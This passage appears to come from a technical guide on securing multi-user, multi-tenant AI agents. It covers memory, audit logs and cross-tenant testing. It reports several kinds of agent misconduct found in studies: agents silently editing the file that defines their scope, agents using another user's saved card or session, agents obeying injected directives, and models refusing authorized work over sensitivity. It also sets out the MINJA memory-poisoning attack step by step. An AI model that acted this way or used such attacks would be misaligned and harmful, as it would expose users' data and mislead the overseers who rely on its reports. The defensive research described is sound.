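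The agents seldom acted on what they saw. With ordinary retrieved notes, one model used another person's login in none of 60 runs, and in 3 of 60 when the notes presented the logins as facts about the current user. To create a deliberately dangerous case, the researchers replaced the user's own login for one app with another person's, left out the owner's name, and put it under a heading that described the logins as the user's own records. Each of the seven models tested used that login in 28 to 33 of 35 runs.

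Naming the owner within the note reduced misuse from 92 to 1 of 305 in pairs of runs that were otherwise identical. A name in brackets at the end of the line helped some models and hardly affected others. In one run, an agent ignored such a name, bought the requested earbuds with the other person's saved card and passed all nine of the benchmark's tests. Adding an instruction to use only the requester's credentials was also much less effective than naming the owner within the note. When memory contained no logins belonging to other people, each model completed three to five fewer tasks with the named notes. Much of the misuse returned if the note wrongly named the requester as the owner.

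This makes owner names a useful second safeguard, but they are not access control because they work only if the model reads them and acts accordingly. In addition to separate stores, So and colleagues recommend using owner names taken from an authenticated session. Passwords are also the easiest case to avoid, since the backend can keep them where the model never sees them. Notes about bank details or agreed discounts must reach the model to be useful, and the experiment did not test those.

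### Deliberate memory injection

An ordinary user can also poison a shared memory on purpose. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, call their method MINJA. The attacker needs no access to the memory itself, only the right to ask questions. To make a medical agent confuse patient A with patient B, the attack proceeds as follows:

1. The attacker asks a normal question about A and adds that A's data is now saved under B.
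2. The agent repeats this claim as a step in its reasoning and answers with B's data. The question and the reasoning go into memory.
3. The attacker asks similar questions, each time with a shorter version of the added claim. The agent retrieves its earlier answers as examples and keeps repeating the false step.
4. Eventually, the memory contains innocent-looking questions about A with reasoning that leads to B. When a doctor asks about A, the agent retrieves these records and follows them.

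Across three kinds of agent using GPT-4 and GPT-4o, an average of 98.2 percent of the attacker's questions produced a poisoned record, and 76.8 percent of the later victims' questions triggered the false reasoning. The rate for victims' questions ranged from 57 percent on MIMIC-III to 99 percent for a shopping agent.

Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) repeated the attack with smaller models in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*. With an empty memory, it succeeded in 62 percent of trials on GPT-4o-mini and 53 percent on Llama 3.1 8B. With six legitimate records already stored, two of them about the victim's patient, it succeeded in under 7 percent of trials on GPT-4o-mini and none on Llama 3.1 8B.

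This result is encouraging, but it comes from a single pair of patients and an attacker who usually made only two poisoned requests. In most of Dong and colleagues' tests, the attacker made fifteen for each pair. Dong and colleagues also varied the number of legitimate records unrelated to the victim. Increasing it from 25 to 100 cut the attack's success rate from 69 to 31 percent on MIMIC-III, but the rate stayed above 80 percent on eICU and in the shop. Correct records about the same patient or supplier probably protect best, so a new supplier with no history would be most exposed.

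Filters have had mixed results. A detection prompt written for the patient swap caught 131 of 135 malicious questions on MIMIC-III but none of those sent to the shopping agent. A general prompt caught more kinds of attack but also flagged 34 of 50 harmless medical questions. Sunil and colleagues scored records for trustworthiness and found that a badly chosen threshold either blocked every record or let subtle attacks through. In *MemPoison* (2026), a benchmark of ten agents, poisoned memories changed 55 to 67 percent of answers without a defence and 27 percent after sanitizing. Records that arrived through tools or other agents did more damage than those from users' own messages.

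Giving each user a separate memory stops MINJA attacks from passing from one user to another. Dong and colleagues correctly object that an attacker could hijack the victim's account. But anyone who controls the account can already act as the victim, so the problem is weak sign-in rather than separate memories. If a team needs a shared memory, the software has to record who wrote each entry and who may rely on it.

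### What a memory entry should record

Ben's instruction about overdue invoices might be stored like this:

```
tenant:   North
author:   Ben, through invoice-agent
source:   Ben's message of 4 December
readers:  Ana, Ben
expires:  31 December
text:     For the December report, count invoices as
          overdue after 60 days.
```

Trusted software fills in every field except the text. If the model wrote the author's name, an injected document could make its own contents look like Ben's instruction. The tenant and reader fields determine who can retrieve the entry. The expiry date ends a temporary rule even if nobody deletes it. Yang and colleagues suggest recording the task as well, so that the agent doesn't apply the December rule to Ana's daily list.

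A memory entry needs separate fields for author and source because they can differ. Suppose Ana asks the agent to read a supplier's PDF, and it saves the new bank account details it finds there. The entry is created in Ana's session, but the details come from the supplier. The agent may use the entry to answer a question about what the PDF contained, but should not rely on it to make a payment. If the entry recorded only Ana's name, the software could not distinguish the supplier's claim from information Ana had provided herself.

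New entries also need a way to replace old ones. MemClaw marks an old fact as outdated when a newer one contradicts it, but an earlier step rejects entries that look like duplicates. Margalit and colleagues found that this step could discard a correction before the service detected the contradiction. For example, a corrected account number is at risk because it may differ from the old one by a single digit.

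### Summaries inherit their sources' restrictions

To save space, agents condense many entries into summaries or extract single facts from them. Anyone who reads a summary learns something about its sources, so FIDES's rule for combined values applies, and only people who may read every source may read the summary. The summary should also expire as soon as any of its sources does.

*Entity-Collision* (2026) describes a memory system without this rule. When a user named Alice noted a meeting, a background step extracted the fact and stored it with an empty owner field. The system let everyone read entries with no owner, so Alice's meeting became public. The fix was one line of code that copied the owner from the original note. A safer default would treat a missing owner as an error.

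The software also has to record which entries went into each summary so that it can update the summary when someone deletes a source or loses access to one. This is feasible, since in Margalit and colleagues' tests MemClaw correctly traced all 50 chains of derived entries, each four steps deep, back to their writers.

The drawback is that one restricted entry can restrict a whole summary. If the agent condenses forty notes about North and one about South into a single summary, only Ben may read it, and Ana gets no summary of the North notes. The software can avoid much of this by grouping entries by their permitted readers and having the model summarise each group separately. Ana can then read North's summary, and only the lessons that draw on both firms are restricted to Ben.

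A more ambitious approach is to share general experience and keep personal details private. ShareMem, the design in *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026), separates reusable lessons from each user's preferences. A person or a system has to sort one from the other, and models do not yet do this reliably. *PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 265 workplace scenarios in which every fact had a list of permitted users. Each user had an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol, and the study compared agents without memory to agents with both a private memory and access to a shared one. The agents with memory gathered 14 to 25 percentage points more of the facts they needed. But the share of restricted facts that reached the wrong user rose from 15–28 percent to 36–50 percent, depending on how strongly the instructions stressed privacy.

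Those leak rates are somewhat high because the researchers ran each scenario three times and counted a fact as leaked if it leaked in any run. They counted leaks the same way for both systems, so the counting method is unlikely to explain the increase. Private information can also enter memory without anyone mentioning it to the agent. *Who Remembers What?* (2026) tests this by planting private information in working files with neutral names, such as a half-completed loan application called `form.txt`, and checking whether it ends up in another user's store. Entries should therefore be readable only by their author until a person or a tenant-approved rule adds other readers.

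### The Asana exposure

A bug in the MCP server of Asana, which makes project management software, exposed customers' data to other customers for about five weeks in 2025. According to UpGuard (2025), a security company, Asana released the server on 1 May, apparently with the bug in it. Asana discovered the bug on 4 June, took the server offline and corrected the code, then notified customers on 16 June. TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data* reports that the bug affected roughly 1,000 of Asana's more than 130,000 paying customers. Asana ruled out an attack, and there is no sign that anybody exploited the bug or looked at another company's data.

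Asana offered customers a post-mortem on request but published no detailed cause, so any outside explanation is a reconstruction. UpGuard concludes that MCP servers need strict tenant isolation, but that lesson would fit almost any fault of this kind. Asana notified only customers whose staff had used the MCP server, and offered them a list of the MCP users whose data others might have read. That fits a shared cache or a reused connection better than a query with no tenant filter. A shared cache or reused connection would have exposed only data the server had already fetched for its users, while an unfiltered query would probably also have exposed companies that had never used the server. But Asana may have limited the notices for other reasons, and it has confirmed neither explanation.

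Shutting down the server stopped further reads but did not delete data that agents had already copied. Asana asked customers to review what they had accessed and delete anything that belonged to someone else, and TechRadar advised them to check AI-generated summaries too. A customer whose memory entries recorded their source and date could have found and deleted everything its agents stored from Asana between 1 May and 4 June, along with every summary derived from it. Without those fields, someone would have had to read each entry and guess where it came from.

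## Testing access across users and tenants

Ordinary software tests can easily miss a fault like Asana's because they only check that a feature works for one signed-in user. In a cross-boundary test, the tester sends the same request as two principals with different rights, having decided beforehand what each should receive. For example, if Ana and Carla both ask for North's overdue invoices, Ana should get the list and Carla should get nothing from North's ledger. The tester needs to check both responses, since an agent that answers everybody would pass the check for Ana and one that refuses everybody would pass the check for Carla.

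*SudoBench* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built from such pairs. The two halves of a pair share the same prompt, document, tool and resource, but differ in one field, such as whether the agent's software has verified the document's author. A model passes only if it acts in one half and holds back in the other. *When Approval Becomes Execution* (2026) also recommends pairing similar-looking tasks and specifying each task's requester, approver, resource, action, recipient and purpose. A proper delivery to a compliance office may differ from an improper one to an outsider only in the recipient.

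### A matrix for North and South

For the invoice agent, three users, two tenants, eight tools and four routes give 3 × 2 × 8 × 4 = 192 cells. Four of the tools read data: they list invoices, search contracts, look up suppliers and open saved drafts. The other four have effects: they post entries, write off debts, pay suppliers and email customers. Suppose the policy lets Ana and Carla use all eight for their own firms, while Ben may only read, and only for the firm he is working on:

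| User | North, reading | North, effects | South, reading | South, effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Allow | Allow | Refuse | Refuse |
| Ben, working on North | Allow | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Carla | Refuse | Refuse | Allow | Allow |

Each entry covers four tools, so the policy allows 20 of the 48 combinations of user, tenant and tool. The tester then tries all 48 by each route:

| Route | What happens in the test | Allow | Refuse |
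|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | The user asks for the action | 20 | 28 |
| Sub-agent | The user asks, and the agent hands the work to a sub-agent | 20 | 28 |
| Stored memory | A note from an earlier session claims that the user may do everything, and the user then asks | 20 | 28 |
| Injected text | The user asks for a summary of a document that contains a hidden request for the action | 0 | 48 |

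Neither a sub-agent nor a note can change anyone's rights, so the first three routes have the same expected results. In the injected cells, the user should get the summary and the agent should not call the tool, because nobody entitled to request the call did so. The access rule blocks only 28 of these 48 calls. The other 20 are actions that the user could have requested, such as a payment from North's account while Ana is signed in. Siu, Shi and colleagues point out that no access list can resolve such cases, because the right decision depends on which text caused the call.

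Ben's 64 cells need a second run after he switches to South, with the expected results for the two firms exchanged.

The tester should derive the expected results from the written policy, by hand or with a separate program. If the test takes its expected results from the product's own policy code, a mistake in that code will appear on both sides of the comparison and the test will pass. Filling in the table can also reveal gaps in the policy before anyone runs a test. For example, if North hasn't decided whether Ben may open a draft that Ana saved, the programmer has probably made that choice by accident.

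### Marked records and verdicts

Before the tests, the tester plants marked records in each tenant, using values that occur nowhere else. South's ledger might include a customer named Walnut 9032. If that name reaches Ana in an answer, a file or an email, and the tester's own prompt did not contain it, it must have come from South. Marked amounts can also reveal mixed totals. If all of North's test invoices are whole numbers and South's single invoice from the paper merchant ends in .07, the tester can tell from the decimals in Ben's total whether it includes South's invoice.

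Searching for exact values misses paraphrases. *CoSec* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of agents that take part in several communities, compared its automated verdicts with human audits of 192 trials. The exact-value checks raised no false alarms but found only a third of the privacy violations. A language model that reviewed the evidence found 94.5 percent. Counting a violation when either method flagged one caught them all but also flagged 5.9 percent of the clean trials. *Harness-MU* similarly searches outgoing answers for protected values, so its filter probably misses paraphrases too.

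Testers should judge each run by the rows that tools returned and by server logs, not by the agent's account of its work. In the hotel experiment by Baig and colleagues, twelve agents tampered with the file defining their scope, and none of them mentioned it to the user. *ToolPrivacyBench* (2026) judges disclosure by the backend's logs of the arguments each tool received. *WeClawArena* (2026) has 620 scenarios built from 124 tasks across different people's workspaces. It scores the task and the attack separately because an agent can finish its work properly and still leak information.

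For each cell, the tester should record whether the agent attempted the action, whether the server allowed it, what came back and who received it. The data is protected whether the server blocks an attempt or the model declines the request, but only a blocked attempt shows that the server's check works. For the sub-agent cells, the tester also needs logs of the messages between agents, which no user sees. *AgentLeak* (2026) defines seven channels through which data can escape, including internal ones, though its large experiment covers only three.

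### Controls, timing and withdrawn permissions

The 60 cells that should succeed are positive controls. If Ana can't list North's invoices, the ledger may be down, so Carla's failure to list them doesn't prove that access control blocked her. The tester should count a refusal only when the matching permitted request has worked. Arceo and Narsing followed this principle in their document-search test, running 300 authorized queries alongside 300 queries for other tenants' documents.

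Some faults appear only when two people use the agent at once. To look for a reused database connection, Ana and Carla can repeatedly send identical requests at the same moment while the server has only one or two connections to share. The tester should cancel some requests halfway, since the reply to an interrupted request can go to the next user. To test caches, Carla must ask just after Ana, and then Ana just after Carla.

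The presence of other users can change a model's behavior, so a team whose agent works in both one-on-one and group conversations has to test both. Yang and colleagues repeated their access-control test with only the attacker speaking. Over up to ten rounds, Claude Sonnet 4.5's privacy score fell by 6.6 points with the attacker alone and by 20.2 points with the other users present. GPT-5.2 did better in groups, leaking in none of the group conversations but in 32 percent of those with a lone attacker.

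Testers also need to check whether access ends when a permission is withdrawn. The tester runs a permitted request, removes the permission, and repeats the request in the same session, in a new session and through any job the agent had already queued. The tester times the first refusal to see whether the delay matches the access token's lifetime or whether something else, such as a cached result, is prolonging access.

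In 96 of CoSec's 208 scenarios, a membership, role or relationship changes before the request being tested. In one, a trusted notice removes Liam from a budgeting group. Liam later claims that Maya had already approved his access to her finances, and the agent must refuse him while still finishing a colleague's checklist. Agents disclosed protected information in 47 percent of the trials that followed a member's removal. The rate was 72 percent after two communities merged, although sharing a workspace after a merger doesn't entitle people to each other's old records. Access therefore also needs retesting after new rights are granted.

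Chen and colleagues classified 795 security failures after such changes. In 19.4 percent, the agent kept applying a permission that had ended, and in 29.9 percent it continued an earlier job or transaction that the change should have stopped.

### Lessons from one test harness

A test harness, the software that runs tests and records their results, can also contain errors. Baig and colleagues document mistakes in their own. One check was meant to show that a malicious search condition could not widen a query to other hotels, but an earlier version recorded a fixed verdict instead of computing one from the result, so the test could not fail. The replacement runs four such conditions and checks which hotels the returned rows belong to. To guard against this mistake, testers can remove the tenant filter in a test copy and confirm that the test then fails.

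Another check could have passed for the wrong reason. The server received a list of permitted hotels with one valid entry and two malformed ones, and returned no rows. The test user had no rows at the valid hotel, so a correct query would also have returned nothing, and the empty result did not show that the server had handled the malformed input safely. Other tests had to show that a valid entry still works.

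The tests of the deployed system's sign-in had a similar gap. They included seven kinds of bad request but no valid token, so a server that rejected everything would have produced the same results. The test of the code that reads users' group memberships was better because it used both valid and altered input. The code first processed every real user's memberships and refused no valid user. It then received seven altered identity claims. It rejected six, and for the seventh it ignored the faulty part and kept the valid part. None of the seven widened anyone's access.

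The hotel experiment also ran over two transports, a command line and MCP. Before pooling the results, Baig and colleagues tested both versions with the same 27 combinations of experimental arm, tool and requested hotel. Both versions served the same calls and returned data from the same hotels.

That comparison covered only enforcement, but the transports also need comparing on what they could record. On the command line, an agent could type a hotel's name even when the tool had no such option, and the server logged the attempt. Under MCP, a well-formed call had no field for the name, so there was nothing to log. The 24 attempts recorded in the 56 trials without a hotel parameter are therefore a minimum, and the lack of recorded attempts under MCP doesn't show that those agents wouldn't have requested the data if they could.

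The server also logged some calls under the wrong trial, because some agents used a session file that belonged to a neighbouring trial. One Claude run that had resisted an injection appeared to have leaked data because another agent had used its session. The researchers found these entries by their timestamps. Their first detector for altered scope files also missed seven of the twelve cases, because it checked for a new file path and those agents had overwritten the original file. Checking the scope in force at each call found all twelve.

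### What zero failures show

Suppose an agent fails a test with probability p each time, independently of the other trials. The chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which that chance drops to 5 percent:

```
(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3
p ≈ 3/n        (for small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p)
```

In the hotel experiment, no leaks occurred in 33 trials with a prompt rule against reading other hotels' data. The 95 percent upper bound on the leak rate is 3/33, or about 9 percent, because a higher true rate would produce at least one leak in 33 trials more than 95 percent of the time.

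Baig and colleagues give 10 percent instead because they use a two-sided interval, which also allows for error at the lower end. That leaves only 2.5 percent for the upper end, which raises the upper limit. With no failures, the upper limit of their Wilson interval is z²/(n + z²). Setting z to 1.96 gives 3.84/36.84, or 10.4 percent. Either figure is sound if the reader knows whether the limit is one-sided or two-sided.

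Both assume that the trials are alike. The 33 trials pooled results from Claude and GPT-5.6, so the bound applies to that mixture, not to either model alone. An attacker also doesn't pick prompts at random, and will reuse any prompt that works.

If the invoice agent leaks nothing in one run of all 132 cells where access should be denied, that result would put its average leak rate across those cells below about 2.3 percent. It would be very weak evidence about any single cell, because an agent that leaks 95 percent of the time still passes one trial in twenty. Lowering each cell's bound to 10 percent takes about 30 runs per cell without a leak, or 3,960 in all. A bound of 1 percent needs 300 trials and would still allow up to 100 leaks in 10,000 such requests.

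The access rule can be tested on every combination of user, tenant and tool instead of a sample, because it is ordinary code that always gives the same answer to the same input in the same state. A program can run all 48 combinations and compare the answers with the policy. If all 48 match, the rule is correct for those inputs. Likewise, reading the list of tools is enough to establish that none has a tenant argument.

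Enumeration has limits too. Amounts and account names have too many possible values to test them all, so testers choose awkward ones, as ScopeGate does. The results apply only to the version tested and don't cover a cache that bypasses the rule. It makes sense to enumerate the policy at every release and use repeated trials for behavior that depends on the model, such as how often it attempts a forbidden action or fails to complete a permitted one.

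### Benchmarks with several users or tenants

Multi-user tests were still incomplete in 2025. Chen and colleagues compared fourteen earlier benchmarks and found that none changed memberships or roles during a test. They also reported that *MAGPIE* (2025) gave several participants private information but did not run complete agent systems. Benchmarks from 2026 go further. In *μ-Bench* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026), voice agents serve groups of two to seven simulated people who interrupt, object and react to what the agent does. An agent succeeds only if it handles everyone's requests correctly and keeps everyone's secrets in the same session.

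| Benchmark | Tasks | Systems tested | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SudoBench* | 135 pairs in a fictional consulting firm | 10 models | 49% of pairs passed when the model knew the user's rights and the source of each text |
| *CoSec* | 208 scenarios in fixed and changing communities | 13 combinations of agent software and model | Privacy violations in 29% to 96% of trials |
| *μ-Bench* | 800 spoken cases, 408 of them with tools | 13 voice agents, 4 of them with tools | Best success rate 65% with tools and 62% without |
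| Muses-Bench, by Yang and colleagues | Guarding restricted data among simulated colleagues, one of three tasks | 26 models | GPT-5.6 Sol: privacy 99.9, usefulness 60.4; GLM-5.3: 98.1 and 92.9 |

The scores measure different things, so they can't be ranked against each other, but they show that refusing too much is a common failure. In Muses-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol almost never disclosed restricted data but often failed to help people who were entitled to it. Claude Sonnet 5 scored higher on helpfulness (84.1) and lower on privacy (91.1).

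*SudoBench* separates the two kinds of error most clearly. Its baseline copies four agent runtimes from the OpenClaw family, none of which gives the model the user's permissions. The two halves of a pair then look identical to the model, so the 5.8 percent pass rate reflects chance. When the models received the user's permissions, the rate rose to 49 percent. An outside check that blocked every unauthorized call would raise it only to 63 percent, because the models failed to carry out the other 37 percent of authorized actions. The most common stated reason was that the data was sensitive. The tests ran in April and May 2026 on models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, so newer models may do better.

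CoSec's results depend heavily on the software around the model. Gemini 3.5 Flash violated privacy in 53 percent of trials in OpenClaw and 77 percent in Hermes, another agent program. A safety instruction lowered DeepSeek 4.1 Flash's rate from 83 to 59 percent in OpenClaw but had no effect in Hermes, where it stayed at 96 percent. The agents could open the protected files and had to decide for themselves what to disclose, so these rates show what to expect if a team leaves that decision to the agent. They don't estimate how often well-built products leak.

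In μ-Bench, the agent declares who requested each tool call, and nothing verifies this declaration. An agent can therefore reach the right final state through a call made in the wrong person's name. Lin and colleagues report one score for the final state and a stricter one that also requires every call to be authorized and correctly attributed. Carla's write-off under Ana's name would pass only the first.

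Injection benchmarks such as AgentDojo don't test for this, because they give the agent only one user. Siu and colleagues object that such benchmarks usually reset the agent between tasks, which hides leaks between sessions, and don't specify who has signed in or which flows of information are allowed. An agent could resist every injection in AgentDojo and still show South's customers to Ana, mix both firms' invoices for Ben and log Carla's work under Ana's name.

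CoSec provides some evidence that resistance to injection doesn't carry over to other attacks. In Hermes, GPT-5.6 Sol violated privacy in 10 percent of trials with injected content, but in 63 percent when another participant pressed it directly and in 85 percent when the attack combined several harmless-looking steps.

In June 2026, the survey *Agents That Know Too Much* found no benchmark that follows data through a database, document search, tools, memory and other agents under one stated policy. A system could pass separate tests of each part and still leak a value that it reads from the database, stores in memory and later forwards to another agent. CoSec, published three months later, tests memory, files and tools together. But it uses files in place of a customer database, and its Hermes agents ran with delegation switched off, so the sub-agent route through North's ledger would still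 need a separate test.

### Running the tests in production

Gateway rules, cache settings and connection pools often differ between test and production systems. The ledger's provider can therefore create two synthetic firms in production, with invented staff and marked records, and run the matrix between them at every release and model change. Both firms have to be synthetic, because if a tester uses a fake account to probe a real customer's ledger and the check fails, the test discloses that customer's data.

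However, new synthetic firms have tidier data than real ones. They have no supplier records created by another firm and no old rows without a tenant, both of which caused problems in the hotel database. The tester should add such records. For the real tables, a query can count the rows that cross from one tenant to another without displaying them. Baig and colleagues did this, and they kept only the response codes from their tests of the live system's sign-in.

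Their agent trials still sent data outside the company, because the models ran on the providers' servers. The earlier trials sent reservation numbers, dates, statuses and hotel names. For the later GPT-5.6 trials, the researchers replaced the reservation numbers and hotel names with aliases and removed the tool that could read guest records. No trial sent a guest's name or contact details to a provider. A language model that judges the results also receives the data, as does anyone who can read the test logs, so those logs need the same protection as the ledger.

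Testing tools that have real effects, such as making payments or sending email, needs extra care. SudoBench's harness never executes a call, which is safe but doesn't test the server's own checks. In production, the synthetic firms can pay each other through a payment service's test mode and send email only to mailboxes that the tester controls. Their accounts should have no rights outside the two firms, or a stolen test password could give access to real ledgers. False notes planted to test the memory route should expire after the test, in case the memory is less separate than its designers believe and a real user's agent retrieves one.

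The marked records can stay in place after testing. If Walnut 9032 ever appears in a real customer's session, the provider learns that the boundary has failed from a record that contains no real data.

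## Audit records that identify the responsible party

A marked record such as Walnut 9032 can reveal that a boundary has failed, but not whose request crossed it. To find out, an investigator goes to the audit log with seven questions:

- Who requested this?
- Which agent acted?
- Under which grant?
- For which tenant?
- On what resource?
- Which rule allowed it?
- Who saw the result?

### A complete record

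Suppose Ben again asks for everything outstanding with the paper merchant, and this time the agent reads only North's ledger. A record that covers all seven questions might look like this, where [S] marks values that trusted software supplied and [M] marks values that the model wrote.

```
[S] time            1 December 2026, 09:12:07 UTC
[S] requester       Ben, account 3107
[S] request         message m-881
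[S] agent           ledger-sub-agent, called by invoice-agent
[S] grant           g-512: invoice-agent may read North's
                    invoices for Ben until 31 December
[S] working tenant  North
[S] action          list_invoices
[M] arguments       status = "unpaid", supplier = "merchant-01"
[S] resource        North: tables invoices, suppliers
[S] filter          firm = North, on both tables
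[S] decision        allowed by rule 14, policy version 32
[S] approval        not required
[S] result          success, 6 rows
[S] recipients      Ben, in a private chat
[S] trace           8f3a61c2d4e94b07a5126c9be07d3f41
[M] stated purpose  "Ben needs North's balance with the merchant"
```

The audit record takes the requester and working tenant from the verified session, and the names of the two agents from the "act" entries of the delegated token. It should also include the policy version with the rule number, because North may rewrite rule 14 next month.

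Although the model chose the arguments, they are good evidence of what the agent did because the tool server copied them from the call it executed. The stated purpose is much weaker evidence. In the hotel experiment by Baig and colleagues, one agent that obeyed an injected directive labelled the other hotel's figures "(Per Corporate audit mode requirements)". An investigator who relied on that label would have found an official-looking reason for the leak that the attacker had written. The stated purpose can help investigators decide where to look, but no access check or detection query should depend on it.

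Audit logs need to include refused calls too, since a burst of refusals may be the earliest sign of an injected instruction. Baig and colleagues' system logs each decision as ALLOW, DENY or ALERT.

Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions from a company's files, email and chats, produces records with many of these fields. Microsoft lists the user, the agent and its version, and each resource Copilot accessed, with the type of access and whether it succeeded. The record also names any policy that blocked or restricted access. The common properties Microsoft lists do not include the grant or the people who saw the answer. For a Teams conversation, however, the record can contain the chat's ID, so an investigator could look up who was in the chat if someone has kept a dated list of its members.

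### Joining the logs of several programs

No single program has all the information in Ben's record. The backend records who sent the message, the tool server records the arguments, and the ledger service records which rows it returned, each in its own log. An investigator has to match the entries. Matching by time works badly on a busy system, where Ana and Ben may both list invoices in the same second.

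A trace identifier solves this. The backend generates a random ID when Ben's message arrives, and every program that works on the request passes it on and logs it. Each step, called a span, also gets its own ID and records the ID of the step that called it. In an MCP call, these values travel in a field named `_meta`, separate from the tool's arguments:

```
"params": {
  "name": "list_invoices",
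  "arguments": {"status": "unpaid", "supplier": "merchant-01"},
  "_meta": {
    "traceparent":
      "00-8f3a61c2d4e94b07a5126c9be07d3f41-51b7e09ac32d4f68-01"
  }
}
```

According to DZone, the `traceparent` value consists of a version number, a 16-byte trace ID, an 8-byte ID for the calling span, and flags. The client software should fill it in, not the model. The three logs then fit together like this, with the IDs shortened:

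```
trace  span  called by  program         entry
8f3a   51b7  -          backend         Ben, message m-881
8f3a   c09d  51b7       tool server     list_invoices, rule 14: allow
8f3a   e412  c09d       ledger service  North, 6 rows
```

The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol removed session IDs, which a tool server could also use to group a client's calls. But it documented three names for tracing data that some developers were already using: `traceparent`, `tracestate` for details specific to one tracing product, and `baggage` for other values sent with the request. The protocol's maintainers explain that fixing these names allows a trace to start in the application that hosts the model, pass through the client and the tool server to the services behind them, and appear as one tree. The revision also deprecates the protocol's logging feature and recommends OpenTelemetry, an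 open standard for collecting traces and logs.

Sending a trace ID is still optional. If a tool server receives none, it has to start its own trace, and the investigator loses the link to Ben's message. Request IDs can't replace the trace ID, because the revised protocol makes the client resend a call under a new request ID if the connection breaks while a response is on its way. An investigator who counted request IDs might conclude that Ana had ordered two payments when she had ordered one. If the client keeps the same trace ID for the retry, the investigator can see that both calls belong to the same request. The idempotency key shows whether the second call was a repeat.

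A trace ID doesn't prove who made a request. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Server Context*, a guide to the official Ruby toolkit, the toolkit passes incoming trace values through unchanged, so a hostile client could send a trace ID copied from Ana's work. Values in `baggage` don't prove identity either. Kube Agentic Networking's *0033 Observability*, a proposal for agents that run on the server-management system Kubernetes, would put the delegating user's ID there. That makes logs easier to search, but the ID is an unverified claim, so the ledger service should take Ben's name from the signed token and raise an alert if the baggage names someone else. Baggage may also travel to outside companies' services, which don't need to know who Ben is.

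Engineers built tracing to find slow or broken steps, and a sample of requests is enough for that. The last two digits of the `traceparent` example are a flag that shows later programs whether the caller is keeping this trace. An audit log has to cover every request, so the software has to write audit entries whatever the flag's value.

### Three detection queries

Once the entries are joined, the provider can search them for mistakes without waiting for a complaint. Here are four lines from the joined log for 1 December:

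| Time | Requester | Working tenant | Action | Resource tenant | Approved amount | Executed amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 09:30 | Ben | North | Read invoices | South | | |
| 10:40 | Ana | North | Write off debt | North | | |
| 11:05 | Ana | North | Pay supplier | North | 2,400 | 24,000 |
| 15:20 | Carla | South | Read invoices | South | | |

The tenant query looks for actions on a tenant other than the one the requester was working for:

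```
SELECT * FROM log
WHERE working_tenant IS DISTINCT FROM resource_tenant
```

The query returns Ben's 09:30 read. It uses `IS DISTINCT FROM`, which treats a missing value as different, so it also returns entries whose resource has no tenant recorded. The usual "not equal" sign, `<>`, would find Ben's read but skip those entries, because in SQL a comparison with a missing value is neither true nor false. If Ben had opened a task that named both firms, the query would have to check the resource against both.

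The rights query looks for actions that the requester had no right to at the time. It needs a table of entitlements in which every right has a start and an end:

```
person  tenant  action          valid from    valid until
Ben     South   Read invoices   5 Jan 00:00   -
Ana     North   Write off debt  2 Mar 00:00   1 Dec 10:00
Ana     North   Write off debt  3 Dec 09:00   -
Ana     North   Pay supplier    2 Mar 00:00   -
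Carla   South   Read invoices   5 Jan 00:00   2 Dec 17:00
```

```
SELECT * FROM log l
WHERE NOT EXISTS (
  SELECT 1 FROM entitlements e
  WHERE e.person = l.requester
    AND e.tenant = l.resource_tenant
    AND e.action = l.action
    AND e.valid_from <= l.time
    AND (e.valid_until IS NULL OR l.time < e.valid_until))
```

This returns Ana's write-off. North had withdrawn that right at 10:00, but the agent was probably still using a token or a stored decision from before then. North gave her the right back on 3 December, so an investigator who checked the log against the current list of rights on 4 December would miss the write-off. The same check would wrongly flag Carla's read, because she left South on 2 December and no longer has any rights there. Most directories store only the current state, so the provider has to save every change with its date, including changes to group membership.

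The approval query compares what a person approved with what the agent did:

```
SELECT * FROM log
WHERE approval_required
  AND approved_arguments IS DISTINCT FROM executed_arguments
```

It returns the payment of 24,000. Here too, `<>` would miss the worst case, a payment that needed approval and has none on record. The comparison must cover all the arguments, not just the amount.

| Log line | Tenant query | Rights query, current rights | Rights query, dated rights | Approval query |
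|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben reads South's invoices | Found | | | |
| Ana writes off a debt | | Missed | Found | |
| Ana pays 24,000 | | | | Found |
| Carla reads South's invoices | | False alarm | | |

The tenant query would also have flagged Carla's earlier write-off. The agent logged it under Ana's name, so the record paired a requester working for North with South's ledger. But if the stale name had belonged to a colleague of Carla's at South with the same rights, none of the three queries would have flagged the record.

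### Logs that name the wrong party

Stale session data can put the wrong name in an audit log, and so can borrowed credentials, as when agents in the hotel experiment used a neighbouring trial's session file. Baig and colleagues argue that any log based on the presented credential records the credential's owner as the responsible party in such cases, and that most production audit logs work this way. They did not survey production logs, but the argument holds for any service that accepts bearer tokens and logs the name in the token. Token passthrough leads to the same kind of error even when no credential has been stolen.

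Baig and colleagues could separate such calls by time because each trial lasted only minutes, but Ana's session lasts all day, so a thief's calls would be mixed in with hers. Logging the user named in the token and the program that proved its identity as separate fields for each call helps tell them apart. If Ana's token arrives from a program other than the invoice agent, the entry shows the mismatch. This works only if the caller has to prove possession of a key, and it fails if the thief controls the agent.

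Two further gaps concern what the agent read. The hotel system used to log only a query's main table, so the joins most likely to leak data were also the hardest to find afterwards. It now logs every table, but not the filter applied to it. Baig and colleagues acknowledge that a query on the wrong tenant within the user's entitlement therefore looks the same in the log as a correct one. Ben's read of South's ledger is such a case, so his record above includes the filter and the working tenant. The tenant query could not run without the working tenant.

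### The Copilot audit log gap

On 4 July 2025, Zack Korman noticed that Microsoft 365 Copilot sometimes gave him information from a file without the audit log showing the access. He was testing a product he was developing at the security company Pistachio, which relied on the log. His article for Pistachio, *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, reports that users could cause the omission on purpose by how they phrased a request, and that it also happened by chance. Michael Bargury of Zenity had reported the problem to Microsoft about a year earlier.

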